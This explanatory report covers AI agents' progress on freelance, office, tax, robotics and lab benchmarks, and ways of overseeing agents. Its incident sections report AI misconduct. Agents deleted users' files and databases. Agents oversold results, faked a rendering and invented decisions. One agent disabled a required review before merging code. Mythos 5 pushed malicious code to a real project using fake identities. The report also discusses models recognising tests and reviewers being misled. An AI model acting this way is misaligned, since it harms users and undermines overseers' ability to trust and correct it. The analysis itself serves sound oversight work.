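The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture are among the largest, and some projects involve data analysis, translation or contract work. The researchers left out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them, and this exclusion lowers the scores. They also left out work that requires a team, physical labour or dealing with clients, which probably raises the scores. A score of 41% therefore doesn't mean agents can do 41% of all remote work.

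The agent gets the brief and the files and works alone. In the original tests, its instructions included "Do not ask any questions." Three trained human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional's version has minor flaws, the judges allow the agent similar ones. The benchmark's main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

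### A ring, from brief to verdict

One client had an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise cut, which is a pointed oval. The brief asked for a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. The client supplied a photograph of the original ring and a table of its specifications.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how newer agents handled this project in July 2026. Each agent had up to 24 hours and a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, including several for 3D modelling. A second agent, acting as a critic, opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The first agent revised the ring until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

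Claude Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but a client would still have rejected it. The prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded and looked unprofessional up close.

A judge who looked only at the pictures could miss worse faults than this. Another client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had faked with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures.

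### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, matched the professional on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, nearly double the 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% in November, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The top score represents about 99 projects, while Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by about one. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval around 41.3% is roughly 35% to 48%.

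Some of the rise up to July came from better working conditions. The 2025 agents could spend up to $30 on computing per project and spent $2.34 on average. The July limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the critic was new. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but did not report by how much, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better conditions. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 probably owes more to the model, since Anthropic reports the two side by side, though their conditions may still have differed.

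The human judging looks less reliable for today's scores than for the original ones. In 2025, the judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost all the work is bad. Two judges who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. Two further checks by Mazeika and colleagues, who re-examined every success and found no wrongly rejected work in a random sample of 50 projects, give better support for the early scores. Close cases must be far more common now that the best agent succeeds about 99 times instead of six, and the researchers expected agreement to fall as the work improved.

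The automation rate also gives equal weight to a cheap logo and an expensive building design. Manus succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value. If later agents also do better on cheaper projects, their scores overstate how much paid work they could replace.

Failed attempts also add to the computing cost of each acceptable project. If every Fable 5 attempt had cost the full $150, its 15.8% success rate would have meant spending about $950 on computing per acceptable project, well above the average price of $633. Most attempts presumably cost less than the limit, but someone would still have had to find and discard about five failures for every success.

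How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer, but on these projects the success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the time people need increases. An agent may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes digital art or coding that would take a person hours. Someone delegating a logo or a floor plan therefore can't use a horizon estimated from software tasks to predict whether the agent will succeed.

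### Why the judges rejected the work

The original study analysed about 400 evaluations and found that 46% of the agents' submissions were too low in quality. About 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% had inconsistencies between files. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. Many of the faults were obvious, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, or a house whose appearance changed between views.

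These percentages describe agents from 2025. The July update gives examples instead of a new count, and the faults in those examples are less obvious. For instance, Fable 5's advertisement for a tree-care company was more smoothly animated and better synchronized with the voice-over than earlier attempts, but it still fell short of professional quality.

Failed work can cost a client more when it is closer to acceptable, because its flaws are harder to notice. A client can reject an 8-second video almost immediately, but a ring with badly shaped prongs might reach the jeweller before anyone objects. In 2025, the judges needed 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a submission was acceptable, and they could compare it with the professional's version, which a client normally can't do.

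### Tax, business workflows and other office work

The benchmark Agents' Last Exam covers professional work in 55 industries that don't involve physical labour. Its tasks include calculating legal fees from a billing register and laying out a circuit board. RDI, a research centre at UC Berkeley, leads the benchmark with the RDI Foundation, and the data company Snorkel AI contributes funding. Each task has a hidden reference answer, and a program with fixed rules grades the agent's work against it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which includes submissions in several harnesses. It fully completed 45.9% of the 122 public tasks and averaged 77.4% with partial credit.

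Surge AI, another data company, made DAYJOB: Tax and ranks models on it. The benchmark has 50 professional assignments with 1,789 files, covering individual returns, partnerships, estates and international taxation. The agent has to investigate the client's records and find issues the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes if it scores at least 95% on a rubric. According to Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed in 10.8% of attempts.

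AutomationBench tests whether agents can use software tools to carry out multi-step business processes. LLM Stats' *AutomationBench* lists Fable 5 at 17.4%. Anthropic reports 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 51.4% for Fable 5.2, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. Neither source defines success, so these scores may be averages of partial credit rather than shares of completed workflows.

| Test | Standard of success | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Best score |
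|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Human judges find the work at least as good as the professional's | 21.3% | 20.8% | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Automatic grading finds the task fully complete | 43.4% | 42.6% | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| DAYJOB: Tax | The work earns at least 95% on a rubric | 9.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| AutomationBench | Not given | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

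### Why agents do better on exactly specified software

In the Codex harness, GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 software projects in Zero2Repo (88%) but completed only 42.6% of Agents' Last Exam, and it did even worse on the freelance projects and the tax assignments. Some of these tasks may be harder than the software projects, but comparing the tests helps narrow down the other causes of the lower scores.

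Whether an agent can check its own work along the way probably matters more than whether the finished work has an automatic check. An agent writing a parser can run it on a sample file and compare the output with the specification, but an agent designing a ring has to look at its picture of the ring and decide whether the prongs are good enough. The lack of an automatic check on the finished work can't be the whole explanation, because Agents' Last Exam has one, and Zero2Repo's agents never saw the acceptance tests while they worked.

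Agents seem to be bad at such decisions. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files in professional programs and decided whether a client would accept the work. It was tuned on four older models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%, but it accepted far too much work from newer models. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, while human judges accepted 8.3%, so more than half of what it accepted was not good enough. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for deciding what to send to a client. A critic agent with the same weakness would often approve a ring too early.

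Strict thresholds probably explain part of the tax score, because an agent could do most of an assignment correctly and still rarely pass. Suppose a rubric has 40 equally weighted items and the agent meets or misses each one independently. With a 95% threshold, it can miss two items at most. An agent that meets 90% of the items on average would pass about 22% of the time, and one that meets 85% would pass about 5% of the time.

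But more lenient grading doesn't explain the higher software scores. Zero2Repo requires every test to pass, while the freelance judges forgive flaws that the professional also left in. Opus 5.5 did much better on Surge AI's finance (42.5%) and healthcare (48.3%) benchmarks than on its tax benchmark (9.2%). Surge AI mentions the 95% threshold only for tax, so either the threshold or the work itself could account for that difference.

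Poor visual and audio judgement explains more of the freelance failures. Mazeika and colleagues found that many agents could not check their work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where they had to look at the result or interact with it. The 2025 agents' few successes included logos, advertisements and separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, so producing images and sound was not the main obstacle. These jobs have one main output, while a building design needs several consistent files.

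Better visual perception alone doesn't seem to be enough, however. On Chartography, a test of reading professional charts, Astra scored 71.0% and Fable 5.1 only 44.8%, yet their scores on the Remote Labor Index were within three percentage points. Reading a chart is, though, different from noticing that a ring looks cheap. Poor visual judgement also can't explain the low scores on work that is mostly documents and numbers. Snorkel AI reports a best pass rate of 15.8% on MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets.

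Unstated expectations affect both the visual work and the tax assignments. A client ordering a ring probably wouldn't specify the shape of the prongs, because a competent jeweller knows what they should look like. Mazeika and colleagues first tried judging projects with detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, so they had judges assess each submission as a whole. The tax benchmark deliberately includes issues that the client hasn't noticed and so couldn't have put in the brief. In Zero2Repo, by contrast, reviewers checked that the documents stated everything the tests examined.

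Unlike the agents, the freelancers could also ask their clients questions. This advantage may be limited, because the researchers selected jobs that didn't inherently require contact with the client and checked that each brief was complete. The professionals supplied the briefs after finishing the work, so some may include details that the client added during the project.

Fable 5.2 succeeded on about 56 more projects than Fable 5.1, apparently without any more information from the client. If the conditions were otherwise similar, missing information can't explain most of Fable 5.1's failures on those projects. Fable 5.2 may have been better at inferring what a professional would do, or better at doing it.

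To test directly whether answering an agent's questions helps, researchers could rerun the freelance projects with the same judges and a client who answers questions. In ICAE-Bench's coding projects, ready-to-run examples helped more than extra questions did. A client who wants a ring designed might therefore get a better result by sending photographs of three rings with prongs they like than by offering to answer questions.

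## When an agent does more than it was asked, or reports success it did not have

A client who rejects a badly designed ring has lost some time and the cost of the computing. But an agent that works on its user's own computer can do damage unrelated to the quality of what it delivers. It can also report that the work is finished and tested when it isn't.

### The deleted home folders

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the investor Matt Shumer reported that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that the same model had deleted his entire production database, which holds the data a live service depends on. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) recounts both cases.

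Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for OpenAI's Codex, said the company had investigated a handful of such reports. He said the deletions were most common when the user had switched on full access mode, which lets the agent run any command on the computer, without a sandbox or automatic review of risky commands (quoted in Willison, 2026). A sandbox limits the files and network connections an agent can use.

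The agent made a small mistake with HOME, the name that programs look up to find the user's personal folder, which holds documents, photographs and most other files. It tried to make HOME point to a temporary folder. When it cleaned up, it deleted the user's real folder instead, presumably because the change had not taken effect or had already lapsed.

Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake", meaning that the agent was trying to delete something harmless and got the target wrong. That explanation fits what happened to Shumer's Mac better than what happened to Lemos's database, since a production database isn't usually stored in somebody's personal folder. OpenAI also said such deletions are extremely rare, but gave no figures.

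OpenAI promised to change the agent's standing instructions, steer users towards safer settings and add safeguards to the harness. By 20 August, Codex checked the target of every deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told the agent not to reuse system names such as HOME and trained the models further to avoid destructive actions. The target check is probably the most dependable of these changes because it still works if the model repeats the mistake, but it covers only deletions. A user called lasertiger blamed a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, for a loss of over $10,000 in an unverified complaint titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*.

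Similar accidents happened before GPT-5.6. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a command with which Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command listed three project folders and then, by accident, the two-character abbreviation for the user's home folder. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored.

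OpenAI's pre-release simulations suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol did things users would strongly object to, such as deleting data, slightly more often than the less capable GPT-5.5. A stronger model may make fewer errors per command and still do more damage, because people let it run more commands with wider access.

### How often agents overstate their results

Lemkin could discover the agent's error by trying to restore the data. Many false reports are harder to notice because users delegate work to avoid looking at every step. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Transluce, a research organisation that studies how to oversee AI, searched 8,600 sessions to measure how often false reports occur. Some sessions came from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

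Transluce defines an agent as overselling when its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. This counts as overselling even if the agent didn't intend to mislead anyone, but only if it could easily have given an accurate report, such as "I did not run the tests".

Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, or about 86 of 4,788. A case is severe if it is flagrant, like an invented test result, or if it has serious consequences, like unchecked code going into live use.

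In one severe case, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user sixteen questions, but it was broken and every answer came back blank. The agent wrote down a specific choice for each question and saved the list as the user's decisions, for other agents to follow. The user then asked why there had been no questions and where the answers had come from.

The 1.8% leaves out milder cases. In one, an agent repaired a website's menu and listed the new link under "Verified working", although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login. The agent had good reason to think the link was there, and the user could check at a glance.

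Claude Opus 5 found the cases by reading each session with a detailed rubric. It listed the agent's claims, looked for evidence behind each one, such as whether an agent that said the tests passed had run any, and decided whether a user would be misled. When Opus 5 marked a case as severe, GPT-5.6 Sol argued as strongly as it could that the agent had done nothing wrong, and could overturn the verdict. The researchers had refined the rubric by reading flagged cases and comparing the results with a small set of sessions they had labelled by hand.

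With 4,788 sessions, the 95% range from sampling error alone is about 1.4% to 2.2%. The method probably undercounts severe cases within that sample, because the second model could remove cases but not add them, doubtful cases counted as not severe, and the researchers found it hard to detect agents that misled by omission. However, both judges are language models and may have misread some sessions in the same way.

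The rate of severe false reports also depends heavily on whose sessions are counted. In Transluce's own sessions it was 0.1%, or about four in 3,627. Someone who ran 100 sessions would have an 84% chance of at least one severe false report at a rate of 1.8%, and about a 10% chance at 0.1%. Transluce's staff may use better models, set different tasks or write clearer instructions, but it isn't possible to tell from the data which of these explains the lower rate.

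Transluce also looked for agents that weakened the checks on their own work without permission, and found severe cases in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. One project required another person's approval before code could be added to the main version. The agent switched that requirement off, added its code, and switched the requirement back on. The code went straight into operation, and the agent had told the user only that the automatic checks had passed and it was "Merging now."

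In their reasoning, agents often justified such shortcuts as small or pragmatic, sometimes after acknowledging the rule they were about to break. Almost half of the severe cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules for review. Since agents can only evade checks that exist, the 1.9% may understate the problem for people who rely on such rules. These cases also suggest that a written rule is weak protection if the agent is technically able to break it.

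### A security test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a more serious case of overreach in July 2026. In a cybersecurity exercise, it had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent had not been instructed to deceive anyone and acted to complete its task.

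AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. These runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

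Several of AISI's choices made this possible. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so these were not the versions available to the public. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But in others, the agent overreached even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

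AISI's general security monitoring eventually flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world. It attributes this partly to ordinary good practice, including the maintainer's review, and says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

The agent may have thought the people it targeted were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Confusion about the setting therefore explains the attacks only partly, if at all. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem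 was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1, in what appears to be a separate set of simulations by Anthropic. Researchers build such simulations to provoke bad behaviour, so neither figure measures how often it occurs in ordinary use.

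UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also found that the newer models more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested. The improvement should carry over to real projects if it comes from training, but it may not if it depends on the models recognising a test.

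### What each kind of oversight catches

The folder deletion was a mistake, while the attack on the open-source project came from pursuing a goal too far. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but they may find more ways to overreach. Limiting what an agent can access helps with both problems.

| Oversight | What it can catch | What it misses | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Any harmful action the user recognises | Harm that looks routine, or that a tired user approves | Grows with every action |
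| Sandbox | Damage outside the permitted files and connections | Bad work inside them | Set-up, plus requests to go outside |
| Limited credentials | Misuse of accounts and data the agent has no access to | Misuse of the access it has | Set-up for each project |
| Automatic review | Most actions that look dangerous | Disguised or ambiguous ones | Very little |
| Backups | Deleted or spoiled files, after the event | Leaked data, sent messages, payments | Set-up, plus any restoring |
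| Final inspection | Faults in the result and false reports about it | Damage already done elsewhere | Minutes to days |

A sandbox that let the agent write only to a project folder would have protected Shumer's files despite the agent's mistake about HOME. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows how a company can require such a sandbox. Its configuration allows only two modes, read-only and writing within a workspace, so users can't switch to full access when the restrictions annoy them.

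A sandbox on a laptop doesn't protect a database on a remote server if the agent has a password that allows deletion. A read-only password would protect it. Limited credentials would also have stopped the agent that switched off the approval requirement, because that required administrator rights. But somebody has to work out beforehand what access the job needs, and the agent will stop if they allow too little.

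A second model can review the actions an agent needs to take outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without approval. With manual approval, people would have had to answer the other 720 requests. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the working agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person.

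These numbers measure how much time the reviewer saves, not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI used artificial test cases to check for mistakes. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. When instructions hidden in something the agent had read led it to try to run hostile code or steal data, the reviewer refused 99.3% of the attempts. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and it never sees what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee, or as protection against a model that hides its intentions.

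Too many manual approvals can also be dangerous, because people find ways around them. A sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had let it run any command beginning with "python" without approval. A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so this permission covers nearly everything the approvals were supposed to control.

Backups are useful because they don't depend on anyone recognising the danger. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* advises anyone who grants broad permissions to have robust backups. If automatic review missed 10% of destructive commands and restoring from a backup failed 5% of the time, 0.5% of destructive commands would cause a lasting loss. This assumes that the two failures are independent, which they aren't if the backup is on a drive the agent can erase.

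Final inspection is the only item on the list that can establish whether the work is good, and the treasurer would have to do it by running the tool on last year's accounts herself. Reading the agent's report would not be enough, because an agent that oversells its work might report that the totals match without having compared them.

### Approving 400 actions, or three

Suppose the treasurer asks the agent to finish her tool and close the club's accounts for the year, and the agent takes 400 actions. In 397 of them, it reads bank files, edits code and runs tests, all on copies in one folder. The other three can't be undone. The agent emails the accounts to the members, files the annual return with the sport's federation, and deletes the original downloads, which the bank no longer offers.

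She would need 67 minutes to approve every action at ten seconds each, and the agent would sit idle whenever she left her desk. Approving only the three, at two minutes each, would take six minutes, plus perhaps 15 minutes to set up the folder. Two minutes also gives her time to read the email and check who will receive it.

If the treasurer has to approve every action, she may even catch fewer dangerous ones. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, testers who had already answered many approval requests were less likely to refuse it. The treasurer's three irreversible actions would probably come near the end, after hundreds of harmless ones. She would probably be more alert if she had only three requests to review and two minutes for each, though the experiment didn't test that.

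The shorter method depends on identifying the right three actions. The agent shouldn't do this alone, because if it mistakes a home folder for a temporary one, it would classify deleting it as routine. A sandbox requires approval for any action that affects something outside the sandboxed folder, whatever the agent believes about the action. This will also stop some harmless actions. At the rate in OpenAI's sample, about 29 of 400 actions would need approval, and an automatic reviewer could handle most of those.

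The treasurer can also shorten the list of irreversible actions. If she first copies the downloads to a drive that the agent can't reach, she can restore any originals it deletes. If the agent has no password for her email or the federation's website, it can only prepare the message and the return, and she sends them herself.

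## Physical tasks: robots and laboratory work

The treasurer's accounting is done entirely on a computer, so an agent with the right permissions could carry out every step. Suppose her club also wants a sensor that sends a warning when the clubhouse pipes are about to freeze. An agent can design the sensor, but a person or a machine has to make it and attach it to a pipe.

### A sensor, from design to installation

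| Step | What an agent can do on a computer | What needs a hand or a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to measure and where | Draft a specification from the club's answers | Somebody looks at the pipes and finds a power socket |
| Design the circuit and lay out the board | All of it | Nothing |
| Write the firmware, the software that runs on the device | All of it | Nothing |
| Make and assemble the board | Prepare the files and the order | Machines make the board, and machines or people attach the parts |
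| Test the device | Interpret measurements and suggest repairs | Somebody connects the power and takes the measurements |
| Install it | Write instructions | Somebody attaches it to the pipe and the wall |
| Calibrate it | Correct the readings in software | Somebody holds a trusted thermometer beside it |

Agents can now do the design steps for some devices of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that Claude designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and that all three worked without fixes to their circuits. Just over a year earlier, Claude models couldn't reliably lay out a circuit board.

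According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 turned a short request into specifications, circuit diagrams, board layouts, firmware and a parts list, and the manufacturer Diode Computers then assembled the devices under the model's direction. EconoTimes notes that the prototypes don't show whether the devices would be reliable over long use or pass commercial certification. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

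Private users are trying the same thing. Svensson (2026, *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*) asked for a synthesizer module that a circuit-board manufacturer could in theory make, and got a complete design after "a bit of back and forth".

Circuit boards suit this arrangement because factories accept standard files and can check them automatically. Diode Computers checks every design against the factory's rules before making a board, then finds the parts and assembles the boards in Brooklyn. The customer can therefore order the physical work like any other product. Installation is harder to order because every clubhouse has different pipes and somebody has to go there.

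### Robot arms in simulation

To do the installation, a robot would need to handle unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar place. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests some of the skills this requires on two robot arms at a table. It has 42 simulated tasks, such as pushing tubes into narrow holes, and 18 separate tasks for real robots. In one simulated task, the robot sees a conveyor belt carry an object out of view and later has to pick out a matching one.

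Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the simulated tasks, compared with 39.4% for Opus 5.5, 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), so the best Fable score more than doubled in about ten weeks.

In July, Chen and colleagues tested 30 robot policies, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The best policy succeeded in 8.8% of attempts and scored 13.1% with partial credit. Human experts who controlled the simulated robot through virtual reality succeeded in 76% of attempts and scored 80% with partial credit. Fable 5.2 is far ahead of the policies whether Anthropic measured success rate or partial credit, and it may be approaching the human experts.

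But Anthropic ran the test itself, and a language model's score depends heavily on how it controls the robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested earlier models on simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose each movement of the arm themselves, they completed 0 to 5.5% of the tasks. They did much better when they supervised a policy already trained to move the arm. On the standard tasks, however, every policy did worse under supervision than alone, because the language models often overrode good movements.

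Simulation also hides how slowly language models react. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while each model decided what to do. They estimate that controlling a walking robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models could issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The delay matters less for an arm fixed to a table, because it won't fall over between commands.

Simulated scores are a poor guide to real ones even for ordinary robot policies. In RoboDojo, a policy called X-VLA succeeded about six times as often as InternVLA-A1 in simulation, but less than half as often on real robots. The real tasks differed from the simulated ones, which may explain the reversal, but a buyer's tasks would differ too. The best policy succeeded in 23 of 180 real attempts (12.8%). It stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but never plugged in a charger.

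### Real robots in homes and factories

In September, the robot company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes around San Francisco that its robots had never entered. The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of attempts. A Chinese report, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026), gives the count as 237 of 420.

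腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that the robot passed the room-tidying task only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. A 56% success rate at tidying would mean the robot handled each of 14 toys correctly about 96% of the time, assuming independent errors.

The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on all three chores in other places, so the result doesn't show how it would do with a chore it had never practised. It was also slow at some of them. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the robot took about a minute and a half to tidy a room but more than five minutes to fold four towels.

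Robots are more reliable when the job is narrower. Clark describes a household robot from the startup Sunday that folded 778 garments of nine types, with a success rate of 99.1%. At that rate, it would fold a basket of 20 garments without a failure about 83% of the time. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the company Aitu reports that its robots successfully separate pieces of one type of fabric, for one product, 97% of the time. Another company reports completing 2,283 factory tasks in eight hours without an error. If that trial was typical, the error rate is probably below about 1 in 760.

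These figures come from the companies that make the robots, and a company can choose which trial to publicise. Aitu's general manager also told Xinhua that humanoid robots perform individual processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people.

BMW's pilot with an older Figure robot lasted much longer. Over ten months and about 1,250 working hours, the robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, an average of one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and improved the factory's wireless network. Speed varies with the job. Xinhua reports that a robot cut a drilling-type task from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9, while Carscoops ran a 2026 article headlined *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

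Salvador reports that buyers of 1X's $20,000 home robot, NEO, can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. The expert's time should count as human oversight, even when NEO completes the task.

### Programming a robot dog

Project Fetch tested whether AI could help people use an unfamiliar robot. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each team to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet.

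Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that a team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and a team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where misleading online advice delayed the other team until the organisers gave it a hint. The team without Claude was faster at some other steps, such as writing a program to drive the robot, although its program was harder to use.

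Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre a second for five seconds, with the other team's table less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. Because there was only one team in each condition, we can't separate Claude's contribution from differences between the people.

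In the follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave the computer-based tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 instead of human teams and ran three trials. On the four tasks both human teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task. The previous year's model, Opus 4.1, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

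Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control where the ball went. People with practice and a hand controller could steer the ball by watching it drift and correcting the next push. The four fast tasks were mostly programming, while fetching required a continuous response to a moving object. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that succeeded, so the robot was capable of the task.

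### Laboratories

AI help may matter less when people have to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

That doesn't prove the help had no effect, and models have improved since. But the team in Project Fetch seemed to benefit greatly from a model of about the same age. Claude may have helped more there because it could write much of the team's code, while an assistant in a laboratory can only tell a novice what to do. The two studies also differ greatly in size and in the participants' experience, so this comparison is only suggestive.

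Machines can do some of the physical work that would otherwise need people. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of producing a protein. The model proposed batches of experiments, the laboratory's machines ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. After more than 36,000 reactions, the cost was 40% below the previous best. Staff still handled the chemical supplies and improved the procedures.

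This laboratory resembles the circuit-board factory. The experiments all followed a similar format that the machines could handle, and instruments measured each result. Somebody would need to set up new equipment before an agent could run a different kind of experiment.

### Why physical work is harder

Real trials are slow and take up people's time. Before each of RoboDojo's real attempts, a person puts the objects back in their starting positions by matching them to an image, and three people score the attempt afterward. Each policy got 180 real attempts, compared with 2,100 in one round of simulation. Equipment has become much cheaper, but that doesn't make the trials faster. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes a working setup built for under €5,000, about a tenth of the cost of one Plappert used at OpenAI around 2019.

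Simulation partly tests several explanations for robots' poor performance. In a simulator, attempts are cheap, researchers can copy or reset the scene, mistakes hurt nobody, and software checks the result. If cost, irreversible mistakes, danger and weak checks were the only obstacles, robot policies should do well there. The best policy in July succeeded less than 9% of the time, so there must be other obstacles too.

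This test doesn't rule out slow trials as a cause, because RoboDojo's policies learned from demonstrations, not by practising in the simulator. Practice in simulation can work very well. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for the robot's body that trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments, and then transferred to real robots. Chen and colleagues warn that simulators can't fully reproduce physical contact, so simulated practice may work less well for plugging in a charger.

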